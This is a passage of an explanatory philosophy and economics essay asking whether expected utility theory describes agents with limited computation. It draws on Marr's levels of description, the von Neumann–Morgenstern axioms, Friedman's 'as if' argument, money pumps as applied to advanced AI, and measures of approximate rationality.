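# Expected utility maximisation as a description of agents with limited computation

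## What are levels of description, and what does expected utility theory claim?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome of an option has a number, its utility. The option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. According to the theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Social scientists and biologists also use the theory to describe agents. They predict how a person, animal or machine will behave by treating it as an expected utility maximiser.

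Describing an agent as an expected utility maximiser specifies the problem it solves, but leaves open the procedure it uses to choose and the brain tissue or circuitry that carries out the procedure. This omission would hardly matter for an agent with unlimited computing power. But real agents have little time and finite memories, and many use shortcuts and approximations, so it is not obvious whether the description is true of them, roughly true, or false. To ask this question properly, we need to separate descriptions of problems from descriptions of procedures, and state clearly what expected utility theory claims.

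### Marr's three levels

The best-known way of separating levels of description comes from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires answering three different kinds of question about it. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The register adds. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, and its properties are the same whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. To explain why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them, Marr appealed to what shoppers find appropriate. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. A customer who buys an item and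 returns it for a refund should have spent nothing. Marr took these rules to single out addition as the right operation. (They do not quite do so, because taking the cube root of the sum of the two prices' cubes also obeys them all. Excluding that operation takes a further condition, such as that two tins cost twice as much as one.) The form of the argument still holds, since one can state the conditions a good solution must satisfy and then show which function satisfies them. Marr called this the computational theory of the device. The *computational level* is the description of what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem, without any account of how the system solves it.

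The *algorithmic level* describes how the register represents numbers and the steps it follows to get from input to output. For example, it might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The choice of notation affects which tasks are easy. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

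A description at the *implementation level* specifies which physical parts carry out the procedure. In Marr's scheme, "implementation" means only this machinery, though programmers often use the word more loosely to include the procedure as well.

The levels constrain one another only weakly. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying as she goes, may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of the register. Marr also mentions a computer, built by W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman from the children's construction set Tinkertoys, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard algorithm that never loses. There are also usually several algorithms for one task, even with the notation fixed, and an engineer may prefer a fast one or a slightly slower one that tolerates inaccurate data. A description at one level is therefore compatible with many different descriptions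 at the level below, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*.

Marr thought the computational level was the most important, and compared trying to understand perception from neurons alone to trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone, without aerodynamics. Whether a computational-level description explains an agent or merely summarises it is still disputed. Marr also thought that knowing which problem a system solves is not enough to tell us which algorithm it uses. To find that out, researchers look at how the system fails, because different algorithms fail in very different ways when a task pushes them to their limits. Such evidence from perceptual experiments led Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio to replace their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, while keeping their computational theory.

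For expected utility, the distinction that matters is between what a system computes and how it does so, and this doesn't depend on there being exactly three levels. An earlier paper by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four, separating the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed from the hardware that realises them. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, added learning and evolution above the other levels and conceded that any complete list is arbitrary.

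Other writers drew related distinctions. The computer scientist Allen Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed describing an agent purely by its knowledge, its goals and the principle that it selects actions it knows will lead to its goals. He considered such a description only an approximation, since nothing guarantees how much of an agent's behaviour will fit it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by working out what a rational agent with its beliefs and desires would do, starting from perfect rationality and revising downward where necessary. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1965), in *Methodological Preliminaries*, distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the speaker's actual use of it, including lapses of memory and attention. Marr cited Chomsky's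 grammar as a true computational theory because it specifies what the structure of an English sentence is, without specifying how anyone works it out.

### The expected utility formula

Suppose an agent must choose an option *a* without knowing which of several states the world is in. Write P(*s*) for the probability of state *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) for the utility of what happens if the agent takes *a* and the state is *s*. The expected utility of *a* is then

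EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over all the states. The formula assumes that the choice does not itself alter the probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about what to put in its place when the choice does, or when it is evidence about the state, but the simple version is enough for an example with two options and two states. The entries for each state are utilities, so no conversion from money is necessary.

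| Option | State 1 (probability 0.6) | State 2 (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |

The sum for A is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and the sum for B is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6. An expected utility maximiser chooses A, even though B has a 60% chance of turning out better.

The classic argument for ranking options by their average utility, rather than by their worst or most likely outcome, is a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it assumes that an agent's preferences meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. *Transitivity* means that if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N. *Continuity* means that if it ranks M strictly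 between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M. *Independence* means that if it prefers L to M, it still does when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportions, so it prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

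We can sketch the proof of the theorem by assigning the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, for any prize in between there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that prize for certain and a gamble that yields the best prize with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. We define the prize's utility as *p*. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst prizes, in which the probability of the best prize is the lottery's expected utility. In the example, the best prize is the 6 and the worst is the 0, so the certain 5 has a utility of 5/6 on the new scale. The agent would therefore give it up only for at least a five-in-six chance of the 6, and option B offers a chance of only 0.6.

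The four axioms on preference single out ranking by expected utility, much as the rules of fair billing were supposed to single out addition in Marr's cash register example. The axioms thus supply a "why" for the computational-level description, provided one finds them compelling. Not everyone does, and independence has attracted the most criticism. The theorem covers agents who always satisfy the axioms, and by itself it implies nothing about an agent who satisfies them most of the time.

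Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Later theorems, by Leonard Savage among others, derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The philosopher Thomas Icard observes in *Resource Rationality* (2023) that this tradition treats the agent as a black box. The axioms concern only preferences, which show in choice, so they can apply even to an animal whose inner workings are nothing like a person's.

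It also means that "utility" can stand for different things. On the reading closest to the theorem, utilities summarise the agent's own preferences, and calling the agent a maximiser means that its choices are consistent in a certain way. But a psychologist may stipulate the utilities of a task to score how well people do it, and a biologist may use them to represent reproductive fitness. Icard lists these among several legitimate uses, and stresses that the utilities need not be the agent's own in any meaningful sense. An agent can be perfectly consistent and still fail to maximise stipulated utilities, such as the payoffs in the table, because it is pursuing something else.

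### Norm and description

The statement "agents choose the option with the highest expected utility" can be read as a norm or as a description. The norm is that an agent ought to choose this way, given its beliefs and values. The descriptive claim is that some population of agents does choose this way, which observation can refute.

People depart from expected utility theory in more than one way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, gives an example. Someone offers you £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The correct answer, "181 and 457", follows from arithmetic you are already certain of. By the laws of probability, you should therefore be certain of the answer too, and you should say it and collect the money. You don't, because you can't work out the factors in time.

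Ellsberg's paradox, which the same textbook discusses, is a different sort of departure. An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green for a prize of £1,000, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue" for the same prize. The first choice maximises expected utility only if they think red is more likely than green, and the second only if they think green is more likely than red. No probabilities fit both choices, unless we suppose that people value knowing the odds as well as the money. Nobody needs more computing time to understand these bets, whereas the failure with the prime factors is purely a failure of computation.

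Neither case counts against expected utility theory as a normative theory, since each shows at most that somebody made a mistake. Both are counterexamples if the theory is meant to describe how people choose, but how damaging they are depends on the purpose of the description. A model in economics or psychology is supposed to capture a robust pattern, and it can do that while getting many particular choices wrong.

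A computational-level description in Marr's sense combines both readings, a claim about what a system computes and an argument that this is the appropriate thing to compute. The psychologists Richard Cooper and David Peebles think it better to keep the two apart. In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, they write that answers to the "why" question are generally more speculative and harder to pin down than answers to the "what" question. Their advice seems sound for expected utility, because someone can accept the axioms as a standard for choice while doubting that any particular creature meets it, or find that a creature's choices fit the formula without believing that they should.

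### One choice, three procedures

On either reading, the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose but not how the agent arrives at them, so an agent might conform to it without calculating anything. For example, three agents might face the choice between A and B and each decide in a different way.

The calculating agent works out both expected utilities, compares 5 with 3.6, and takes A. It could instead go state by state and note that B gains 1 over A with probability 0.6 and loses 5 with probability 0.4, an expected difference of −1.4. The two algorithms take different intermediate steps but agree on every possible problem, which is multiple realisability in the strict sense.

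Another agent uses a rule of thumb and chooses whichever option has the highest payoff in the most likely state. State 1 is the most likely, and B's payoff there is 6 while A's is 5, so the agent chooses B every time it faces this problem and loses 1.4 in expected utility each time. The rule is not always wrong. If only B's payoff in state 1 changes, the rule and the calculation both select A when that payoff is below 5, and both select B when it is above about 8.33. Between those values, the rule selects B and the calculation selects A.

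The sampling agent does no multiplication either. It draws a few states at random according to their probabilities, perhaps by imagining how things might go or recalling how they went before. It then compares the options' average payoffs over those draws. A always averages 5. B averages 6 times the fraction of draws that are state 1, so the agent takes B only when that fraction exceeds 5/6. With three draws, all three must be state 1, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the agent takes A with probability 0.784. With five draws, four in state 1 would give B an average of only 4.8, so all five must be state 1. This has probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, so the agent takes A with probability 0.922.

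More draws help in the long run, but not every extra draw helps. An agent that draws a single state takes A with probability 0.4, which is worse than tossing a coin. At seven draws the probability of taking A falls to 0.841, because drawing state 1 six times out of seven is now enough to make the agent choose B. As the number of draws grows, the probability of taking A approaches 1, because the share of state 1 approaches 0.6, which is below 5/6.

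By the standard of the cash register, only the calculation realises the computational-level description "choose the option with the highest expected utility". The rule of thumb and the sampling procedure compute other functions, which select that option on some problems, or with some probability. Cooper and Peebles note that processing limits, such as a small working memory, may mean that the function a system actually computes only approximates the one in the computational-level theory. They relate this to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, where the ideal function belongs to competence and the processing limits to performance.

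Intuition is not much help in deciding how far that latitude extends. A shop would return a cash register that totalled only 92 bills in 100 correctly, and nobody would insist that it was really an adding machine. Yet a shopkeeper with the same record in mental arithmetic can add, though she sometimes makes mistakes. The sampling agent with five draws has about the same record on the choice between A and B, and could be described either way. Watching a single choice does not settle the matter, because the sampler will usually take A, as would the calculator or an agent that chose A out of habit. How to measure closeness to the maximum is a further problem, but even when every number in the example is known, we still have to decide which of these procedures maximise expected utility.

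## Can an agent maximise expected utility without calculating it?

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that expected utility theory does not require people to list all their options and calculate the expected utility of each. Some critics think it does require this at every step, which nobody could manage. Someone walking to the shop for soap could at any moment turn round, break into a run, check her shoelaces or start humming the national anthem. On the critics' reading, she would have to imagine the possible outcomes of every such option, then multiply and add to find the best one.

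An agent complies with the principle of maximising expected utility if it takes an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative. The principle does not restrict how the agent chooses the act. So two agents with the same probabilities and utilities who take the same act comply equally well, even if one calculated the expected utilities and the other acted on reflex.

An *as-if maximiser* is an agent that chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, whatever process produces its choices. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) separates the claim that a system is an as-if maximiser from the stronger claim that it contains explicit probabilities and utilities and computes with them. The weaker claim is enough to predict what the system will do.

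Calculating expected utility can even lead to a worse outcome. A musician who tried to work out the expected utility of every note she could play next would probably lose her place, and even if she kept it, she would enjoy the performance less.

### Turn left, turn right, or compute

The textbook includes an exercise about an agent at a junction. The agent can turn left, turn right, or compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If computing takes time or effort, one of the turns generally has a higher expected utility than computing does, and the reader has to explain why.

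Suppose turning left has an expected utility of 10, turning right has 8, and computing which is better reduces utility by 1. An agent that computes and then turns left has an expected utility of 9, while one that turns left straight away has 10. Whatever the numbers and whatever state the world is in, computing leads to the same result as the better turn, minus the utility lost by computing. Decision theorists would say that taking the better turn at once *dominates* computing. It seems to follow that an expected utility maximiser should never calculate expected utilities.

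This reasoning fails for anyone who doesn't yet know which turn is better. Suppose a traveller has all the relevant figures but hasn't done the arithmetic. She thinks it is equally likely to give 10 for left and 0 for right, or the other way round. As far as she can tell, each turn is worth 5 and computing is worth 9, so she should compute.

However, expected utility theory in its usual form has no room for her state of mind. The figures on the paper entail the answer, so, as with the prime factors of 82,717, the laws of probability require her to be certain of it already. An agent that met this requirement would learn nothing by computing. (Such an agent might still pay to look at a signpost, because its evidence doesn't entail which way the signpost points.)

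Chess shows how strong the requirement is. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. If two players knew everything that follows from the rules and cared only about winning, they would agree to a draw or one would resign before the first move. The argument against computing applies to players like these, but for everyone else we need an account of when a computation is worth the time and effort it takes.

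### How to avoid relying on luck

It is hard to see how an agent could always take the best act without working out which act is best, except by luck, and a random choice that happens to maximise expected utility doesn't seem rational. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers partly by pointing out that ideal agents already know what their evidence entails and so have nothing to work out. This solves the puzzle by stipulation for ideal agents, but not for the woman on her way to buy soap. Something other than explicit calculation has to connect her choices with expected utility.

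Sometimes one option is obviously better than the others whatever happens, and the agent only has to notice this. An agent can also choose by habit. In the earlier example, A gives 5 for certain, and B gives 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. An agent that habitually takes A maximises expected utility every time it faces this choice. This isn't luck if the agent formed the habit because A had served it well, or because it once calculated the expected utilities.

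Following a plan can also save computation. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop is motivated to carry on, and the textbook treats this as a negative value she places on abandoning the plan. Suppose that walking is worth 10 to her, taking the bus is worth 11, and abandoning a plan has a value of -2. Before she decides, the bus is better. Once she has set out on foot, the bus is worth 9, so she maximises expected utility by walking on, even though her original decision was a mistake. People who value obeying orders or imitating their peers can also maximise with little computation. The textbook suggests that the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's paradox may be similar, since it saves people from working out how probable a green ball is.

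But these shortcuts don't all succeed for the same reason. The habit of taking A succeeds because it is a good way to get payoffs the agent already wanted. The planner maximises because she now assigns more utility to doing what she was already going to do. Similarly, a soldier who values obedience highly enough will maximise by obeying any order, however disastrous. An agent can't make maximising easier by changing what she values if a psychologist has stipulated the utilities or if they represent numbers of offspring.

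Selection can also link choices to expected utility, even in an agent that has no idea why it acts as it does. Icard notes that when utility stands for reproductive fitness, the available "actions" are the traits an individual might have had. An insect's reflex may maximise fitness because insects with other reflexes left fewer descendants. Trial-and-error learning does something similar within one lifetime. But selection works only on the variants that arise, and in the circumstances they meet. For example, if B's possible prize rises from 6 to 9, its expected utility becomes 5.4, but an agent that takes A from habit still gets 5.

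### Friedman's "as if"

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of as-if maximisation in a 1953 essay. In economic theory, a firm expands production until the cost of one more unit equals the income from selling it. Critics had objected that few managers consult schedules of these quantities, but Friedman thought the objection was irrelevant. He pointed out that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. Nobody believes he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result. Friedman argued that competition has a similar effect on firms, because those that come close to maximising their returns, whether by habit or by chance, prosper and expand, while the rest lose resources.

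Friedman held that an as-if hypothesis must include the circumstances in which its formula works. For example, a compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather does not. By that standard, "firms maximise their expected returns" is incomplete until someone specifies which decisions it covers and how large an error it allows.

Friedman also conceded that knowledge of the process can be useful. He suggested that the leaves of a tree are positioned as if each were seeking as much sunlight as possible. Yet he preferred the explanation that leaves grow more densely where there is more light, because it belongs to a more general theory with more implications to test. Knowing the process would also help us predict how the billiard player copes with a sloping table. If he solved equations, he could adjust as soon as someone told him the angle, but if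 he relies on practice, he will miss for a while. We can't use the as-if hypothesis to predict which will happen until we know the range of conditions it covers.

*The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about Friedman's essay of the same title, describes a continuing controversy over his principles. Some people credit them with making economics a successful science, and others blame them for its failure.

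### Which comes first, preference or utility?

So far we have supposed that an agent has certain probabilities and utilities, and asked whether its choices match them, but views differ on what these numbers are. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that until the early twentieth century most writers on utility took it to be a psychological quantity, often the balance of pleasure over pain. Many economists now regard utilities and probabilities as only a way of representing preferences. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this the behaviouristic interpretation, and contrasts it with the mentalistic interpretation that philosophers typically adopt, on which the numbers stand for something psychologically real.

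*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, calls the two sides *realists* and *constructivists*. Realists think that an agent's degrees of belief help to cause its preferences. Constructivists think that the preferences are fundamental, and that their pattern explains why a particular probability function fits the agent.

If preferences come first, an agent has no independent utilities that its choices could fail to maximise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that suitable utilities exist whenever the preferences satisfy the axioms, whether or not anyone calculates them. The puzzle about luck then becomes how so many preferences came to fit together. The textbook raises the hope that real people can reliably satisfy these constraints without computing expected utilities. This is a lot to hope for, because the axioms cover every possible lottery and there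 may be no efficient procedure for satisfying them all.

The draft paper's examples show that an agent's preferences alone reveal little about its beliefs. We have assumed that the agent choosing between A and B gives state 1 a probability of 0.6. Suppose instead that it thinks the two states are equally likely, but cares 1.2 times as much about any payoff in state 1 and only 0.8 times as much about any payoff in state 2. Then A is worth 6 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, which still averages 5, and B is worth 7.2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, which still averages 3.6. Every other option defined on these two states also keeps the same expected utility, so the agent's choices among them can't show which description is correct.

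A constructivist holds that there is no further fact about the agent's beliefs for the probabilities to match. A realist holds that an agent who thinks state 1 more likely differs from one who thinks the states equally likely. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a version of realism that still allows some changes of notation. For example, multiplying every probability by ten doesn't change the beliefs being represented, but changing 0.6 to 0.5 does.

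Philosophers often favour the mentalistic interpretation because they want decision theory to explain choices by beliefs and desires, as people do in everyday life. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want such explanations should interpret preferences behaviourally, as economists do.

Realism doesn't imply that agents calculate, either. The sampling agent described earlier imagines state 1 in about six draws out of ten. That tendency could be a real degree of belief, even though the agent never multiplies a probability by a utility. Realism does allow an agent to choose B by mistake, out of habit, when its beliefs and desires favour A. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, an agent that habitually chooses B prefers B, so its choice isn't a mistake of this kind.

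### Does every agent maximise something?

If utilities only have to fit behaviour, we may be able to find some that fit any behaviour. The simplest method starts from an agent's policy, the mapping from the situations it may face to what it does in them. We then assign a utility to every complete history that could unfold, including everything the agent does. A history gets 1 if the agent always acts as the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the probabilities of events outside its control, an agent that follows the policy is certain to produce a history with utility 1. No history has a higher utility, so the policy maximises expected utility. The same method works for any policy, whether the agent walks in circles all day or wins chess championships.

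In an example from Bales, a buyer who has an apple pays a penny to exchange it for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. She seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, which violates transitivity. But perhaps she wants a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. On that description, her preferences don't form a cycle and she maximises expected utility. Bales concludes that if there is no limit on the utilities and probabilities involved, we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

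We also can't use the recipe to predict what an agent will do, since we can't write down the utilities until we know what the agent does in every situation. We need restrictions to get a claim that could turn out false.

One restriction limits how finely we may describe outcomes. If the fruit buyer doesn't care when she has which fruit, we may not distinguish an apple now from an apple later, and her preferences are cyclical after all. But some finer descriptions are legitimate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses the economist Mark Machina's case of a mother who can give a treat to her daughter Abbie, give it to her son Ben, or toss a fair coin to decide. She prefers the toss to either gift. If she cares only about who gets the treat, the expected utility of the toss is halfway between those of the two gifts, so it can't exceed both. If she also values fairness, "Ben gets the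 treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben simply gets the treat", and her preferences make sense. This appeal to fairness isn't ad hoc if it also predicts other choices, such as her tossing a coin for the front seat of the car.

We can also restrict the utilities, which is Bales's main remedy. If we fix the utilities in the choice between A and B at the stated payoffs, and the probability of state 1 at 0.6, an agent that takes B isn't maximising expected utility. Bales adds that we need to constrain the probabilities too. In this example, taking B does maximise expected utility for an agent that puts the probability of state 1 above 5/6. Bales thinks the description would remain uninformative without this constraint, but that is slightly too strong, because with the states and payoffs fixed, no probabilities could justify choosing an option that pays 4 in both states when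 A pays 5 in both.

These restrictions require knowledge of the agent. For future AI systems, Bales suggests extrapolating from current training methods or assuming the utility functions will be fairly simple. He considers the need for such knowledge a serious drawback, because the appeal of the as-if claim was that it seemed to yield predictions from almost no assumptions.

Asking what an agent would do if its options were different also helps, provided that a payoff must keep the same utility from one problem to the next. Without that requirement, the recipe can still reward the agent for following its policy, since a policy already covers situations that never arise. With it, we can estimate the utilities from some choices and use them to predict others. For example, an agent that calculates and an agent that takes A from habit behave alike until B's prize rises to 9, when only the calculating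 agent switches. Under these restrictions, an agent can still maximise expected utility without calculating it, but we can find out that a particular agent doesn't maximise it.

### Money pumps

Competition or hard experience might force an agent to satisfy the axioms, however it makes decisions. *Money-pump arguments* seem to support this idea. They aim to show that an agent whose preferences violate an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off.

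As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, the argument that the fruit buyer will end up with her original apple and three pence less assumes that she doesn't look ahead. If she knows what offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. Once she had the carrot, she would exchange it for the apple, so accepting the carrot would leave her with the apple and three pence less. She prefers the banana to that, so she will stop there. She hasn't been exploited, because she has paid one penny for a fruit she likes better than the apple.

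She can still lose a penny under a different series of offers. Suppose she begins with the carrot and can pay a penny to keep it and end the trading. If she declines, she can exchange the carrot for a banana and stop. If she declines again, she can exchange it for an apple or keep it. At the last offer she would take the apple, since she prefers apples to carrots. Foreseeing this, she would take the banana at the second offer, because she prefers it to the apple. So at the first offer she is choosing between a banana and a carrot that costs a penny, and she pays the penny. Had she declined every offer, she would have kept both the carrot and the penny. A buyer who preferred carrots to bananas, bananas to apples and carrots to apples would have declined them all.

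An argument inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of AI, applies this reasoning to advanced systems. On this argument, developers will put great effort into making such systems competent, and a competent system won't accept guaranteed losses. It would therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales examines the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to those of humans) and rejects it.

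Part of Bales's case concerns the continuity axiom, for which nobody has found a money pump. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.01%, or any smaller amount. That may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee the agent a loss. Bales accepts that we could assume continuity for simplicity, or use a weaker theory without it.

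He also doubts that a system would gain much by making itself immune to money pumps. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows about the agent's inconsistent preferences and has the means and motive to exploit them. Consistent preferences don't protect an agent against fraud, threats or traders who know the market better. The agent could put the effort of becoming consistent into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, possibly because our preferences are finer-grained and can conflict in more ways.

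A company board, for example, can have cyclical preferences even if each director's preferences are transitive. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards vote this way, in a ruthlessly competitive environment. Bales regards this as suggestive rather than decisive. It also bears on Friedman's argument about firms, because competition eliminates firms for failings that cost them money, and violating an axiom may rarely do so.

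Bales reaches a weaker conclusion, that the pressures on advanced AI will push it towards behaving like an agent that nobody can money-pump, especially in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. A system could behave like this by calculating expected utilities, by relying on habits from its training, or even by following a crude rule. For example, a fruit buyer who declined every offer on principle would keep her carrot and her penny, and someone who saw only her refusals couldn't tell whether she had calculated the expected utility of each offer.

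## When does an approximate maximiser still count as a maximiser?

An agent could reasonably be called an approximate maximiser if it picks the best option in most of its choices, or if it comes close to the best in all of them. These are two of several ways to measure approximation, and an agent can do well by one and badly by another.

*Payoff loss* is the expected utility of the best option minus that of the option the agent chose. *Choice agreement* is the share of decisions in which the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent's options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, and it picks the worse one half the time. It loses an average of 0.01 per choice. Another agent picks the worse option only 1% of the time, but its options differ by 100, so it loses an average of 1 per choice, a hundred times as much.

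We can work out both measures for the sampling agent, which chooses between A (5 for certain) and B (6 with probability 0.6, otherwise nothing) by imagining a few states and averaging the payoffs. B's expected utility is 3.6, so the agent loses 1.4 on average each time it takes B. If we raise B's prize to 8, B's expected utility becomes 4.8, and the mistake loses the agent only 0.2 on average but is much harder to avoid.

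| Choice | How often the agent picks the worse option | Cost of the mistake | Average payoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options 0.02 apart | 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Options 100 apart | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| A or B, three draws | 21.6% | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| A or B, five draws | 7.8% | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| A or B with a prize of 8, 100 draws | 31% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

An agent *converges* on the maximum if its chance of picking the best option approaches 1 as it computes more. The sampling agent converges, but we can't infer from this how well it does after any particular number of draws. For example, it loses 0.22 on average with seven draws, twice as much as with five.

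Suppose an agent estimates each option's expected utility and picks the option with the highest estimate. If no estimate is wrong by more than *e*, its payoff loss is at most 2*e*, because at worst it overestimates the option it picks by *e* and underestimates the best one by *e*. But accurate estimates don't guarantee high choice agreement. When two options are 0.02 apart, errors of 0.02 are enough to make the agent choose the wrong one every time. An agent with poor estimates may also choose perfectly. For example, if it overestimates every option by 3, it still picks the best one because the ranking hasn't changed.

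Some researchers ask instead how much the chosen option resembles the best one, or how far down the ranking it comes. *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables* (Kwisthout and Schroeder, 2024) compares fast methods of finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, mainly by counting how many parts of the answer differ from the correct one. But an option can closely resemble the best one and still be much worse. For example, a plan for crossing a desert might match the best plan in every detail except that it includes too little water.

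### Measuring approximation in people

We know the utilities in these examples, but economists who study people usually have to infer them from the same choices they are assessing. One method is to give each participant a series of budgets to spend on assets that pay out in different states, with prices that vary between budgets. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from an experiment of this kind with 154 participants and three states. Participants knew that one state had a probability of one third. They didn't know the probabilities of the other two, but had no reason to think either was more likely than the other.

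The researchers scored each participant on an index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. To calculate it, one shrinks the budgets just until the choices no longer conflict with a theory, and the score is the fraction of the budgets that remains. A score of 0.9 means that the participant may have wasted up to 10% of the budget through inconsistent choices. Twenty participants scored a perfect 1 when the theory was that they maximised a utility function of any form. Nobody scored 1 for expected utility, and 28.6% scored above 0.9. The scores for expected utility were similar in a matching experiment where participants knew all three probabilities, so not knowing the odds doesn't seem to explain the shortfall.

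How many of these people approximately maximised expected utility depends on where we draw the line, which expected utility theory doesn't tell us, and on what we measure. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) point out in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* that Afriat's index in its usual form, which allows any utility function, can miss obvious violations of expected utility. Suppose two states are equally likely, and that an asset paying 1 in state 1 costs 1, while an asset paying 1 in state 2 costs 2. A buyer with a budget of 12 buys two of the cheap assets and five of the expensive ones. She could have bought five cheap ones and two expensive ones for 9 and had the same even chance of ending up with 5 or 2, so she wasted a quarter of her money. The usual index still gives her a score of 1, because she might care more about money in state 2, but the version for expected utility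 gives her 0.75.

Echenique and colleagues instead measure how much a person's probabilities would have to change from one choice to the next for all the choices to maximise expected utility. Changing the utilities or the perceived prices instead is mathematically equivalent. In the example, unless the buyer likes risk, she would have to treat state 2 as at least twice as likely as state 1. This measures how large the error in her reasoning would have to be, while Afriat's index measures how much money the error costs her. In three experiments with over 1,000 participants each, people who scored close to 1 on Afriat's index varied widely on the new measure.

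Who counts as more rational can depend on whether waste is measured in percentages or dollars. Someone who wastes 10% of a $50 budget loses $5, while someone who wastes 2% of a $1,000 budget loses $20. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that correlations between rationality and characteristics such as income or education can change sign when researchers switch units, though experimental data were less sensitive to the switch.

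### What counts as friction?

Perhaps "agents maximise expected utility" is an idealisation that leaves out agents' computational limits, just as physicists leave out friction when they describe a block sliding down a plane. The frictionless description is useful because it isolates the effect of gravity, and because real blocks come closer to it as friction decreases.

Arguably, an approximate maximiser still counts as a maximiser if its errors are random rather than systematic. If each member of a large group has a better than even chance of picking the best option, and they err independently, the majority will almost certainly be right. But if they all use the rule of thumb of picking the option with the highest payoff in the most likely state, they will all make the same choice, even when another option has higher expected utility.

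However, random errors don't always favour the best option. A sampling agent that draws one state estimates B's value as 6 with probability 0.6 and as 0 otherwise. Its estimates are unbiased, since they average 3.6, which is B's true value. But the agent wrongly chooses B 60% of the time, so most agents in a large group of this kind would choose wrongly. The losses also don't cancel out over many choices, since every mistake loses some expected utility and no choice has a higher expected utility than the best one.

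Systematic errors don't rule out an idealisation either. Friction always slows the block, but we can leave it out of the description because we know what it depends on, can measure it separately, and can watch the block approach the ideal as we polish the surface. The better test is therefore whether an agent's errors come from an identifiable limit and shrink as we relax it. The sampling agent passes because with enough draws it will almost always take A, although more draws don't improve its choices at every step. The agent with the rule of thumb fails because it would still take B however long it applied its rule.

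Human errors seem to be of both sorts. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, mentions people who walk along a highway because it doesn't occur to them to take the nicer route through the park. A reminder would fix this. The chapter also mentions people who ignore evidence against their opinions. With more time, they may just ignore more evidence.

### Competence and performance

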